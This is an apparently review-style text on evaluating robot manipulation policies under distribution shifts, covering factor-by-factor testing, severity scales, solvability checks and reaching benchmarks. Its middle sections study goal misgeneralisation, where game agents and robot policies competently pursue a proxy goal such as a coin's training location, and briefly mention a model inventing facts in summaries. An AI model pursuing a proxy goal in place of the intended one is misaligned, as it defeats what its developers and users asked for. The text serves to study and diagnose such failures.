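If a tester changes one factor and success falls, that factor is the likely cause. Researchers had noticed that a new kitchen countertop hurt a robot policy more than new distractor objects did, but they could not tell whether the countertop's appearance or its height was responsible. In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) therefore shifted one factor at a time on a real robot that picked up named objects. Success was 91.7% with no shift, 88.9% with new backgrounds, 83.3% with new lighting, 80.6% with new distractors, 52.8% with new table textures and 45.8% with new camera angles. They used the same patterned paper for the backgrounds and the tables, so the difference between those two results came from where the pattern was.

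They also tested pairs of factors in simulation. If P(A) and P(B) are the success rates under each shift alone and P(A+B) is the rate under both, their measure was

(P(A+B) − min(P(A), P(B))) / min(P(A), P(B))

A value of 0 means the pair is exactly as hard as the harder of its two factors. For 16 of the 21 pairs, the value was between −6% and 6%. The two pairs tested on the real robot gave similar results. Xie and colleagues concluded that researchers can study such factors individually.

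More recent work does not support this as a general rule. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) applied six changes to LIBERO tasks, first separately and then all together. The changes affected the camera, the lighting, the arm's starting pose, the image quality, the accuracy of the arm's movements and the wording of the instruction. Every condition used the same 400 combinations of task, starting state and change settings.

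This design let them count two opposite outcomes. In an emergent failure, the policy succeeds under each change alone but fails when all six are combined. In a compensated success, it fails under at least one change alone but succeeds when all six are combined. For OpenVLA-OFT at medium severity, 13.50% of the combinations were emergent failures and 13.75% were compensated successes. These nearly cancelled, so the average moved by only 0.25 percentage points even though more than a quarter of the outcomes had changed. Analysing averages, as Xie and colleagues did, cannot reveal these opposing changes.

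The results also varied between policies. Under all six changes at the mildest severity, 75% of failures by a policy called VLA-JEPA were emergent. Chance may explain some of these, because this policy's actions are partly random. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the tests for such policies and found similar rates, but this does not show that the same starting states failed both times.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports a larger effect. One change altered the size of a container's opening and how the object had to fit into it, and the other altered an object's colour or surface. Five policies succeeded in 70% to 88% of episodes under the first change and 87% to 99% under the second, but in only 9% to 13% under both. The combined change may have made most of the tasks impossible, rather than exposing a weakness in the policies. The benchmark has eight test tasks, and four of the five success rates were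 at or within a few points of one in eight, the rate that would result if seven of the tasks had become impossible. The paper describes careful checks of the single changes but no separate check of the combinations. Running a scripted robot with full knowledge of the scene could show whether the tasks can still be completed under both changes.

Testing every combination of six changes would take 64 conditions. Sawada and Kasahara used seven, testing each change alone and then all six together, so they cannot tell which changes interacted. A reasonable plan is to start with single changes and then add the combinations that the robot is likely to meet in use. The plan should also include any combination needed to distinguish between two rules, as scene B does for colour and shape.

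### How large a change to make

A test at only one size of change can fail to distinguish between policies, because they all pass if the change is too small and all fail if it is too large. Testers therefore often use several sizes. Xie and colleagues drew camera and table positions from ranges of 2.5, 5 and 7.5 cm either side of the usual position, and found that the drop in success roughly doubled as the range widened.

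Some changes have no natural common unit. A camera can turn by some number of degrees and also move back by some number of centimetres. Sawada and Kasahara divide each alteration by a fixed scale for that parameter and combine the results as a distance:

r = √(u₁² + u₂² + …), where uᵢ = (size of alteration i) / (scale of parameter i)

The three grades are r = 2, 4 and 8. To get u, each change is divided by its scale, which is 3.48° for turning the camera around the scene and 6.4 cm for its distance. Turning the camera by 8.35° gives u = 8.35/3.48 = 2.4, and changing its distance by 20.5 cm gives u = 20.5/6.4 = 3.2. Together they give r = √(2.4² + 3.2²) = 4.

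The researchers chose the scale for each factor, so changes to two different factors with the same value of r are not necessarily equally large. At the highest grade, a VLA called UniVLA succeeded in 3.8% of episodes with camera changes and 88.8% with lighting changes. This shows that UniVLA performs badly under camera changes of that size, but different scales would have given a different gap. Any ranking of factors by difficulty, including the one by Xie and colleagues, depends on the choice of scales in the same way.

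The lowest grade should be mild enough to show where performance starts to fall. RoboPRO's cluttered scenes have between 6 and 15 obstacles. Most of the loss appeared between 0 and 6 obstacles, and adding more made little difference, so the results do not show whether one obstacle would have been enough to cause most of the loss.

Severity can also depend on what a change means for the task. *SegDAC* (2025) tests simulated robots with easy, medium and hard visual changes. The medium changes alter the scene substantially but avoid giving an object the colour of another important element. The hard ones do this on purpose, for example by making the table the same colour as the cube. A policy that finds the cube by its colour could pass the medium test and fail the hard one.

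A counterfactual change also has a minimum useful size. Suppose an episode counts as a success when the hand ends within a distance s of the target, and the hand usually stops within a distance e of the place it is heading for. If the tester moves the cube by less than s + e, a "go left" policy may still succeed by going to the cube's old position. With s = 50 mm and e = 20 mm, the cube has to move by more than 70 mm.

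### Keeping the task solvable and the right action visible

A failure is evidence about the policy only if success was possible. For this reason, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* attaches a condition to each of its 22 changes. For example, a new obstacle must leave a complete collision-free path, and a resized container must still have room for the object. In each of six rounds of review, the researchers ran π0.5 twice on each of 1,648 altered tasks, watched the videos, and corrected or removed faulty cases. Such videos can reveal a misplaced object, but they do not prove that a task can be done if the policy fails every time.

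A scripted controller that receives the true positions of the objects gives stronger evidence that a changed task is still possible. Chen and colleagues ran one on the LIBERO-PRO tasks where π0.5 had scored 11.0% when the requested task was changed. The controller succeeded in 90 of 100 episodes, so most of π0.5's failures were not due to impossible tasks. Another policy's success can also show that a task is possible. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, a change to the timing of actions reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 0%, but LingBot-VA still succeeded in 86.7% of episodes.

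The policy must also be able to tell which action is right. If the target were completely covered or a second red cube were added, the policy would have to guess how to "reach the red cube". For the same reason, Li and colleagues required that instructions mentioning other objects still identify a single target. The right action can also be unclear for less obvious reasons, as Chen and colleagues found when they mirrored training scenes from front to back and the main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the image.

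The purely behavioural changes in the taxonomy of Gao and colleagues are a special case, because neither the first image nor the instruction reveals them. For example, a robot cannot tell that a box is heavier than usual until it tries to lift it. Failure on the first attempt is therefore not evidence that the policy relies on a shortcut, and a fair test has to give the policy time to notice the difference and respond.

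## Deciding what to record: a lost skill or a wrong goal

A robot arm that misses a moved cube may have stalled, or it may have gone smoothly to the cube's old position. The success rate is zero either way. Stalling or wandering because the scene is unfamiliar is a capability failure, meaning the policy no longer acts competently. Going smoothly to the old position is goal misgeneralisation, meaning the policy still acts competently but pursues the wrong goal.

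A lost skill and a wrong goal need different fixes. Practice at grasping may help an arm that fumbles, but not one that goes to the wrong place. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a case where improving a policy's skills can make matters worse. The policy plans with two learned models, one that predicts the outcomes of its actions and one that predicts reward. If the reward model is biased, improving the outcome model only helps the policy plan more competently for the wrong goal.

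### The coin and the cheese

The method for telling the two faults apart comes from experiments with video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and is rewarded only for getting past enemies and obstacles to a coin. In the 100,000 computer-generated training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test levels, it was in a random place that the agent could reach. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, still dodging the obstacles.

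Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. They counted a capability failure when an agent died or got stuck, and goal misgeneralisation when it missed the coin but reached the end. Random placement in 2% of training levels made goal misgeneralisation much rarer, and more randomisation reduced it further. They measured capability failures on levels like those in training and goal misgeneralisation on the test levels, so the two rates come from different episodes.

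An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so the researchers worked out how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see. Even the agents that had never encountered a randomly placed coin in training missed it less often than that, which suggests that the coin had some influence on them.

In a maze game, the agent had to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. Agents trained with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner still used location as a cue unless the region was quite large.

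An agent can learn the wrong goal even if that goal doesn't perfectly match the right one in training. In another game, agents collected keys to open chests, and only the chests earned a reward. Agents trained where keys were scarce went out of their way to collect every key when keys were plentiful, even though half were useless.

Identifying which wrong goal a policy has learned can take a further test. In CoinRun, "move right" and "go to the end wall" both fit the agents' behaviour. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent continued through it all 114 times it got there, which fits "move right".

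### A formal definition

The researchers also defined goal misgeneralisation mathematically, using an idea from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. An observer can describe a system as a device, by stating which output follows each input, or as an agent, by stating what it optimises. Write τ for the path that the system takes, R for a possible goal and d for a possible device. The probability of the path under each kind of description is

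p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over all goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over all devices d

where η is the weight that the observer gives to each goal or device in advance. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the test is low and p_agent(τ) is greater than p_device(τ), on average over its test paths. If the reward is low and the device description fits better, the fault is a capability failure.

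Langosco and colleagues calculated these probabilities for paths on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. They treated every accessible square as a possible goal, and modelled a device as choosing its next move based on the kind of square in front of it. Paths that led directly to the goal's location in training were classed as agent-like with a probability of 0.9999, compared with 0.07 for paths that wandered at random from an unfamiliar starting square. The researchers had scripted the paths to represent each fault, so the result shows that the definition separates clear cases, not that it works on a trained policy. They also acknowledge that useful weights are hard to choose and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. Testing a robot arm with cameras therefore requires a method that takes less computation.

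### Scoring the wrong goal as well

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) used a simpler check. Its agents also searched mazes for cheese, which in training was usually in the top left corner. "Go to the corner" is a proxy goal because it calls for much the same behaviour as the true goal in training but not elsewhere. The researchers call a level non-distinguishing if every optimal way of pursuing the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, as when the cheese is in the corner. Most levels with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

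A low score on distinguishing levels could come from a lost skill or a wrong goal, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues made two more measurements. They scored the agents on non-distinguishing levels, and they scored them again on distinguishing levels as if reaching the corner earned the reward. Agents that ignored the cheese did well on both, so they could still find their way through a maze but went to the corner instead of the cheese.

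In another experiment, the check showed that the agents lacked skill. The researchers trained agents on levels chosen to make their scores as low as possible. In most versions, about 80% of the chosen levels were impossible because walls cut off the cheese. These agents did badly even with the cheese in the corner, so a wrong goal could not explain their low scores.

The main experiments varied the share of distinguishing levels in training. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents pursued the proxy goal until this share reached about 10% in the corner maze and in a game with keys and chests. In a maze where the proxy goal was a dish that usually held the cheese, about 1% was enough. Regret-based methods instead train more often on levels with high regret, which is the best possible score minus the agent's score. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the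 cheese is not in the corner, so it gets more practice on those levels. In the corner maze, all these methods produced agents that went to the cheese when only 1% of levels were distinguishing. They still failed when such levels were rare enough, and one did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests because it estimated regret badly.

Ordinary training can miss the problem when few levels distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the proxy goal perfectly on every level is then at most α below the best possible average. If α is 1%, it loses at most 0.01, which is easy to overlook in a training score.

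The thresholds of 1% and 10% are specific to these games. In the dish maze, the researchers deliberately showed the dish in six channels of the agent's input and the cheese in only one. When the dish also had only one channel, even ordinary training was fairly robust with few distinguishing levels.

### What carries over to a robot arm

These experiments involve game agents that learned by reinforcement learning and choose from a few simple moves. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how an arm would behave, but the same test design can be used for an arm. The tester moves the target away from its usual place and scores the behaviour against both locations. The main difference is that the game agents practised on thousands of different levels and learned to navigate in general, whereas an arm trained on a few dozen similar demonstrations may have learned little more than one movement.

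A policy controlling a real arm can also have the skill for a task but choose the wrong object. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports tests of a version of the VLA π0.5 on picking up, placing and stacking objects. The policy often took the nearest object or another wrong one, and it succeeded in 32% of trials, counting each partial success as half. The researchers then steered the same policy towards a target given from outside, for example by a click on the camera image. Success rose to 79% without retraining, so in many of the failed trials the policy could have made the right movement.

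Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, found many failures of the opposite kind. In 50 simulated tasks that involved putting one object on another, they recorded whether the gripper came close to the correct object, whether it grasped that object and whether it completed the task. The table gives some of their results for the VLA π0, which they trained further on a public robot dataset.

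| Condition | Came close to the correct object | Grasped it | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 99.0% | 77.8% | 47.6% |
| Unfamiliar object to put it on | 100% | 66.1% | 24.4% |
| Instruction needing common sense, with distractors | 38.9% | 17.2% | 10.6% |

The success rate is the share of episodes in which the gripper comes close to the correct object, multiplied by the share of those in which it then completes the task. On the original tasks, the second share is 47.6/99.0, or 48%. With an unfamiliar object to put things on, the gripper always comes close to the object it has to pick up, but the second share falls to 24%, which indicates a loss of skill. With common-sense instructions and distractors, the second share is 27% and the gripper also comes close to the correct object much less often, so the policy may have both lost skill and pursued the wrong goal.

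### What to record in a reaching test

Before the test, the tester should list the places where the hand might go. If the cube has moved, these are its current position, its position in training and the positions of the other objects. It also helps to add a control spot that none of the suspected rules would lead to, about as far from the starting pose as the others. Like the invisible coin, it shows how often the hand reaches a spot by chance.

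For each episode, the tester can then record:

- **Destination.** This is the object or place where the gripper first closes or makes contact, or where the hand first comes to rest if the task involves neither. For a robot with two arms, the record should include which arm moved, because a policy can choose the right object and use the wrong arm, as *Sight* (2026) points out.
- **Distance to each candidate over time.** If h(t) is the position of the hand at time t and cᵢ is the position of candidate i, the distance is dᵢ(t) = ‖h(t) − cᵢ‖. A plot of these distances shows whether the hand headed for one place throughout or changed course.
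- **Path quality.** A simple measure is the straight-line distance from start to destination divided by the distance the hand travelled. A hand that travels 50 cm to a point 40 cm away scores 0.8. Collisions, stalls and jitter need separate counts.
- **Task success.** The tester records this by the same rule as in training.

The gripper's destination is a stricter measure than its closest approach to the correct object. Fang and colleagues counted an approach if the gripper was near the correct object in any frame, so passing over it on the way to another object would also count.

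Path quality can be judged against the policy's own episodes under training conditions. If 95% of those episodes score at least 0.7, a wrong reach that scores 0.85 counts as competent, while one that scores 0.3 does not. The tester should set the threshold before looking at the test results.

Each failed episode then gets one label.

| Label | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| Competent reach to a wrong place | The destination is a listed candidate other than the requested object, and the path is as good as in training |
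| Right place, failed task | The hand goes to the requested object first, but the task fails later |
| No competent reach | The hand stalls, wanders or collides and never arrives at a candidate |
| Unclassified | The record fits none of the other labels, or the hand stops too close to two candidates to tell them apart |

*Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) is a good model for this step. It gives each of 63 failed episodes one main label, using logged records and written rules. The labels describe only what the robot did, not whether its memory failed, although the tasks were meant to require memory.

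The "unclassified" label keeps odd behaviour from being counted as a wrong goal. In *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, an online discussion, a researcher recalls testing whether a language model would invent facts when summarising essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but the team left this case out of their paper because the model seemed to do "weird stuff" rather than competently pursue a goal. But if many unclassified reaches end at the same spot, the tester has probably left a candidate goal off the list.

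One competent reach to a wrong place isn't enough to establish goal misgeneralisation. Suppose the arm makes 40 such reaches. If 36 end at the cube's training place, the policy behaves as if that place were its goal, but if they are spread evenly over four candidate places, no single goal explains them. The tester also needs episodes in which the cube is in its training place and the rest of the scene is as new as in the main test, including any new tablecloth. Success in these episodes shows that the policy's skills have survived the other changes, as the non-distinguishing levels did for the maze agents.

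### Whether a policy has a goal at all

A sceptic may object that a policy only maps images to movements and need not contain anything that corresponds to a goal. On this view, an arm that ends up at the place it reached in training may just be repeating a movement.

But the label only requires that the behaviour match the pursuit of a goal. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by what the policy "appears to optimize", not by what is inside it. Even a system that just maps inputs to outputs can be easier to describe by a goal. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in the Go-playing program AlphaGo. The network can play well by choosing each move directly from the position, without searching ahead. A full description of its mapping would be a huge list of numbers, so it is much simpler to say that the network tries to win. But they consider the two kinds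 of description about equally simple for a thermostat.

A goal label is useful if it predicts what the policy will do in new situations. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on 108 maze agents, each trained to reach one coloured shape or two in turn. For each of 276 pairs of objects, they ran each agent for 100 episodes in mazes containing both objects and recorded which it reached first, if either. They used three quarters of the pairs to calculate a score for each object, so that the difference between two scores gave the probability of choosing one over the other. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

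The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, although training had not required them to be. The evidence comes from one type of network in one kind of maze. Shape tended to influence these agents' choices more than colour did, whereas an agent trained by Langosco and colleagues to reach a yellow line usually preferred a yellow gem to a red line.

For an arm, a new starting pose can help distinguish "goes to the training place" from "repeats the training movement". Suppose the policy outputs changes of position and the tester starts the hand 10 cm further to the right. The hand will end up 10 cm to the right of the training place if the arm repeats its movement, but will still reach the training place if the arm heads for it. If the policy outputs absolute positions instead, even a memorised sequence can bring the hand back to the training place. The tester can then report where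 the hand went, but can't tell from this test which description is right.

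## Simple reaching: shifting the target, the starting pose and the appearance

Even when an arm has only one target and no instruction to follow, the tester can change the target's position, the arm's starting pose and the target's appearance. For position, *Improving Task-Parameterised Movement Learning Generalisation with Frame-Weighted Trajectory Generation* (Sena, Michael and Howard, 2019) distinguishes interpolation, where conditions are new but within the range the robot has already met, from extrapolation, where they are outside it. Many learning methods do well at interpolation but worse at extrapolation.

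An interpolation test can make two methods look more alike than they are. Sena and colleagues compared two ways of learning a reaching path from four demonstrations. The standard method blends a description of the path relative to the start with one relative to the goal. Their version gives more weight to whichever description matters more at each moment. When they left out one demonstration at a time and predicted its path, the average error was 0.279 for the standard method and 0.197 for theirs. When they moved the start far from the demonstrated area, the average task error was 1.10 for the standard method and 0.04 for theirs.

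### Targets outside the training region

Weihing and Eivazi gave their policies the target's coordinates, so a failure could not come from misreading an image. They trained policies for the UR5e, a commercial six-joint arm, in four simulated workspaces of increasing size. The smallest was a cube with 30 cm sides, 45 cm in front of the robot. The front workspace covered the half-circle ahead of the arm, the upper workspace a full tabletop setting, and the full workspace everything the arm could reach.

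Every episode had a new random target, so a policy's score in the workspace where it trained measures interpolation. Further tests used workspaces where the policy had not trained. As before, reaching the target did not count as a success if the arm also hit itself, so the last column covers episodes with neither a success nor a collision.

| Trained in | Tested in | Reached the target | Hit itself | Missed without a collision |
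|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cube | Small cube | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Small cube | Front | 13.9% | 14.3% | 71.8% |
| Small cube | Full | 4.0% | 63.2% | 32.8% |
| Front | Front | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Front | Full | 64.5% | 18.6% | 16.9% |
| Upper | Full | 94.5% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| Full | Full | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Full | Small cube | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The policy with the perfect training score did worst under the shift. It was also the quickest to train, needing 1.5 million steps, while the policy trained in the front workspace needed 10 million to reach 99%. Policies trained in larger workspaces did no worse in smaller ones.

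A policy that had learned the arm's geometry in general would work everywhere, but a small workspace also allows simpler rules. Take the joint that turns the whole arm on its base. Let x point forwards and y to the left, and let the hand be at a distance r from the base's axis and at an angle φ from straight ahead. The hand's position is then (r cos φ, r sin φ), and turning the base anticlockwise by a small angle Δφ changes y by about

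Δy ≈ r cos φ · Δφ

In front of the robot, cos φ is positive, and the rule "turn anticlockwise if the target is further left than the hand" moves the hand towards the target. Behind the robot, cos φ is negative, and the same rule moves the hand away from the target. As long as the hand and the target both stay in front, training includes no case where the rule fails. This rule is only an illustration, because Weihing and Eivazi did not examine which rules their policies had learned.

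The results also do not show whether the small-cube policy had a wrong goal. In the front workspace, its hand ended an average of 21 cm from the target. It might have gone to the point in the training cube nearest the target, or it might have wandered. A tester could distinguish the two by also recording the hand's distance from that point.

### Why collisions need their own count

The small-cube policy's success rate fell from 13.9% in the front workspace to 4.0% in the full workspace, and its usual failure changed from missing the target to making the robot hit itself. This is more serious on a real robot, because a collision can damage the arm, while a miss only wastes a few seconds. A collision also ended the episode, so the record does not show where the hand would have gone.

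Three simple baselines put these figures in context. An agent that moved at random hit itself in 30.0% of episodes, less than half as often as the small-cube policy did in the full workspace. An agent that stood still never hit itself and never reached the target, so a low collision rate means little without the success rate. The third baseline received joint angles that would put the hand on the target and moved straight to them. It succeeded in 36.9% of episodes with a 1 cm target and 51.0% with a 2 cm target, and it hit itself in 22.2%. A correct final pose was therefore not enough, because the arm also had to reach it without hitting itself and stop accurately.

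Weihing and Eivazi also placed a spherical obstacle at a random position and trained each policy with one fixed obstacle size. The table shows how all the policies performed with an obstacle with a radius of 10 cm. The last column is again the remainder.

| Obstacle radius in training | Reached the target | Hit the obstacle | Hit itself | Missed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacle | 75.8% | 21.3% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
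| 2.5 cm | 84.4% | 6.6% | 3.8% | 5.2% |
| 5 cm | 84.2% | 5.2% | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| 10 cm | 82.6% | 4.1% | 4.3% | 9.0% |
| 20 cm | 81.4% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 10.3% |
| 30 cm | 80.3% | 3.3% | 4.7% | 11.7% |

The policy trained with the smallest obstacle had the highest success rate, but it hit the obstacle twice as often as the policy trained with the largest. Training with larger obstacles seems to have made the policies more cautious, so they hit the obstacle less often but missed more targets. The paper concludes that policies trained on small obstacles perform poorly with larger ones. This test supports that conclusion for collisions but not for targets reached, where the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs.

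Weihing and Eivazi found that adding the obstacle's size to the observation brought no benefit. They say this is likely because the size never changed during training, so the policies could not have learned to allow for it.

When the obstacle's radius increased from 2.5 cm to 30 cm, the success rate of the policy trained without an obstacle fell from 84.4% to 60.3%, and its obstacle collision rate rose from 12.5% to 37.3%. The paper's text gives this baseline a success rate of 86.6% and a collision rate of 10.3% but doesn't state the obstacle's size, so the table's figures are safer to compare.

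### A new starting pose

The 98.9% score in the full workspace came from a policy that always started with its joints in a limited range of angles. When Weihing and Eivazi let the arm start anywhere in its full joint range, that policy reached 60.1% of targets, and its self-collisions rose from 1.0% to 17.8%. A policy trained with the full range succeeded in 95.9% of episodes, so the task was still feasible. Limiting the starting poses had therefore raised the training score by 3 percentage points but lowered the score with varied poses by 36 points.

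Many of the new starting poses may have physically matched poses from training. Elsewhere in the paper, Weihing and Eivazi describe halving the range of starting angles from 720° to 360°. If the limited range here is the same one, it already covers a full turn of each joint. A joint at 270° puts the arm in the same place as a joint at −90°, so most of the new poses would look identical to training poses and differ only in the numbers in the observation. If the policy outputs changes of angle, the same output would also usually be correct, except near the limit of a joint's travel. The shift would then be close to a nuisance change, and the policy would be failing because it treats two angle values for the same pose as different poses.

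A tester could check this explanation by giving the policy the sine and cosine of each angle instead of the angle itself, since these are the same for 270° and −90°. If the drop disappeared after retraining on the limited range, the way the angles were represented would have been the cause. Weihing and Eivazi advise starting training episodes from poses across the full joint range. They warn that starting each episode where the last one ended, as some earlier work did, may lead to poor generalisation.

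### Later tests with unseen goals

When the test region contains the training region, the average score mixes interpolation with extrapolation. Let f be the share of test targets inside the training region, and let S_in and S_out be the success rates inside and outside it. The reported score is then

S = f · S_in + (1 − f) · S_out

The policy trained in the upper workspace scored 94.5% across the full workspace (S) and 98.8% within the upper workspace (S_in). If half of the test targets were in the upper workspace, its score outside that region (S_out) would be about 90%.

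*Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained policies on goals from one quadrant of the workspace and tested them on goals from all four, so f is known to be 1/4. A policy that always succeeded in the training quadrant and always failed elsewhere would score 25%. The paper compares an ordinary policy with a rotation-equivariant one, whose structure ensures that rotating the scene rotates the action by the same amount. This property should help, because goals in the other quadrants are rotated versions of the training goals. The equivariant policy generalised better, but both policies scored lower than when trained on goals from the whole workspace.

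Reporting results for each region separately avoids the mixture. In *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Jeong, Shin and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm on 20 goal positions. They tested it on goals just outside the training region and on goals at the far corners, at about 1.9 times the training radius. A separate network inferred a code for the goal from recorded movements and their rewards, and the policy acted on this code instead of the goal's coordinates.

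Policies in such systems train only on codes for training goals, so a new goal can produce a code that the policy was not trained on. Jeong and colleagues therefore also trained their policy on artificial codes, pushed outwards from the average of the real ones. It succeeded in 60% of episodes on the training goals and 53% on goals just outside them. The earlier method that did best on the unseen goals fell from 65% to 43%. At the far corners, no method exceeded 10%. Each method had only three training runs, so the ranking is less certain than the sharp drop at the corners.

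The new method's average return (total reward per episode) fell less sharply, from 1,692 on the training goals to 1,575 just outside them and 1,108 at the corners. This would fit a hand that still moves towards the goal but stops short. Confirming this would require the return for standing still and the hand's final positions.

Test goals can also lie in a gap within the training data. In another experiment, Jeong and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot on goals in an outer ring and tested it on goals inside the ring. Their outward codes pointed the wrong way, and the method did about as well as the version without them. A tester should plot the training targets, because checking only the minimum and maximum of each coordinate would miss a hole in the middle.

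Adding a camera and a longer task can make the effect of a new goal position harder to interpret. In *Bilinear Flow Policy*, Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues (2026) studied policies that receive camera images and a goal, usually given as coordinates. In simulation, a standard policy succeeded in 91% of episodes with goals from the training region and 30% with goals outside it. On a real robot, the rates were 85% and 18%, averaged over two tasks: putting a mug on a plate and inserting a pipette into a test tube.

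On the real robot, the standard policy often failed at the first step, grasping the mug or pipette, even though only the goal had moved. The plate's position is an irrelevant factor (v) while the robot is grasping the mug, but becomes a relevant factor (u) once the robot has to put the mug down. A low success rate with a moved goal may therefore mean that the policy went to the wrong place, or that the unfamiliar goal position disrupted an earlier step. Recording the stage at which each episode failed would distinguish these cases.

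Jung and colleagues' method starts from a similar training example and learns how to adjust the action for the differences between that example and the new case. It raised success on unseen goals to 79% in simulation and 50% on the real robot. When they tried a more expressive network, the standard policy's success on unseen goals fell from 30% to 20%, although every policy in that comparison succeeded in at least 94% of episodes with familiar goals. For the standard policy, lower error on held-out demonstrations did not consistently come with lower error on unseen goals.

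*What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark with 9 in-distribution and 17 out-of-distribution tasks for policies that learn from recorded data. In its experiments, imitation learning with weighted examples generalised better than reinforcement learning methods that are deliberately pessimistic about actions missing from the data.

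### Reaching from camera images

A policy that sees its target through a camera can also fail because the target looks different. *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents* (Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues, 2021) is an early large study of this problem, from before VLAs. The robot was a single finger with three joints in a bowl-shaped arena, and it had two seconds to reach a cube fixed at a random position. The simulation was adapted from *CausalWorld* (2020), a benchmark that lets researchers change individual properties of a scene. *Causal Counterfactuals for Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes CausalWorld's 12 evaluation protocols, each of which changes particular properties within specified ranges.

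Träuble and colleagues first trained an encoder network to compress each image into ten numbers and a decoder network to rebuild the image from them. They then froze the encoder and trained a policy by reinforcement learning. The policy received the ten numbers together with the finger's joint angles and velocities, so the encoder was its only source of information about the cube's position.

At each step, the reward was 750 times the reduction in the distance between fingertip and cube. If d₀ is the distance at the start and d_T the distance at the end, the distances in between cancel out when the rewards are added up:

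total reward = 750 (d₀ − d_T)

The success score also measures progress. If d_min is the distance when the fingertip touches the centre of a face of the cube, the score is

success = (d₀ − d_T) / (d₀ − d_min)

or 0 if the finger ends no closer than it began. For example, if d₀ is 23 cm, d_min is 3 cm and the finger stops at 5 cm, the score is 18/20, or 90%. An average score of 90% therefore does not mean that the finger touched the cube in 90% of episodes.

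For the reaching task, the researchers trained 20 policies with different random seeds for each of the study's 240 encoders, and repeated the whole set with a penalty that encourages a policy to ignore unneeded inputs. Almost all the policies scored near-perfectly in training.

### New colours, a new shape and a real robot

The cube could be any of 12 colours, evenly spaced around the colour wheel. The encoder trained on eight colours and the policy on four of those eight (Dittadi, 2023, *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations*). This left four colours that were new only to the policy and four that were new to both networks.

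The division helps locate a fault. If a policy fails on a colour that the encoder was trained on, the ten numbers should still describe the scene correctly, so the policy is the likely cause. If it fails only on colours that neither was trained on, the encoder may have described the scene wrongly. Dittadi shows examples in which the decoder rebuilt cubes of new colours in a colour from training, often with the wrong rotation.

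The cube's colour and position were both random in each episode, so the system could not learn to use colour as a shortcut. The colour tests therefore measure whether the system can still find the cube, not whether it had relied on a misleading cue.

Träuble and colleagues then tested 960 policies with a sphere instead of the cube, a shape that neither the encoder nor the policy had been trained on. When the sphere had the policy's four training colours, every policy ended within 5 cm of it on average, and the mean success score was about 95%. With colours new only to the policy, more than 98.5% of the policies ended within 5 cm. With colours new to both networks, almost 70% did, and the mean success score was above 80%. The new shape alone reduced performance only slightly, and most of the drop appeared when the colour was also new to the encoder.

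For the most demanding shift, the researchers ran policies on the physical robot without further training. They tested 960 policies with a red cube at two positions, and many scored well. Red was a training colour, but real camera images differ from simulated ones in many other ways, so the encoder's inputs were still far from its training data. The researchers then chose 50 policies that had scored highly on a test with real images, and tested them with green and blue cubes at four positions. About 80% of these policies placed the finger within 5 cm of the cube. Given this selection, the figure is not an estimate for a typical policy. Many policies also reached a green sphere.

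Adding random noise to the images while training the encoder improved results both on unfamiliar colours and on the real robot. Träuble and colleagues tested whether it helps if the encoder stores each property of the scene in a separate number, which could let a policy ignore the number for colour. They found no benefit once they accounted for how accurately each encoder described the scene. The penalty on unneeded inputs generally helped with new colours, but not noticeably more for the encoders that separated the properties best.

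### Predicting the shifted scores

Policies with higher training rewards tended to do better under the milder colour shift, where the colours were new to the policy but familiar to the encoder. Training reward did not predict performance on colours new to both. Nearly all the reaching policies were close to perfect in training, so any ranking by training reward is based on small differences.

Scores on the hardest colours in simulation did predict results on the real robot. This helps in choosing among policies on this platform, but does not show whether simulated tests predict real behaviour in general.

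Träuble and colleagues also found a much cheaper predictor that requires no policy at all. It tests the encoder as follows:

1. Train a small network to work out the joint angles and the cube's position and rotation from the encoder's ten numbers, using images in the policy's training colours.
2. Give it images with the shift of interest, such as new colours or real photographs.
3. Measure its average error. The lower the error, the better the encoder should support a policy under that shift.

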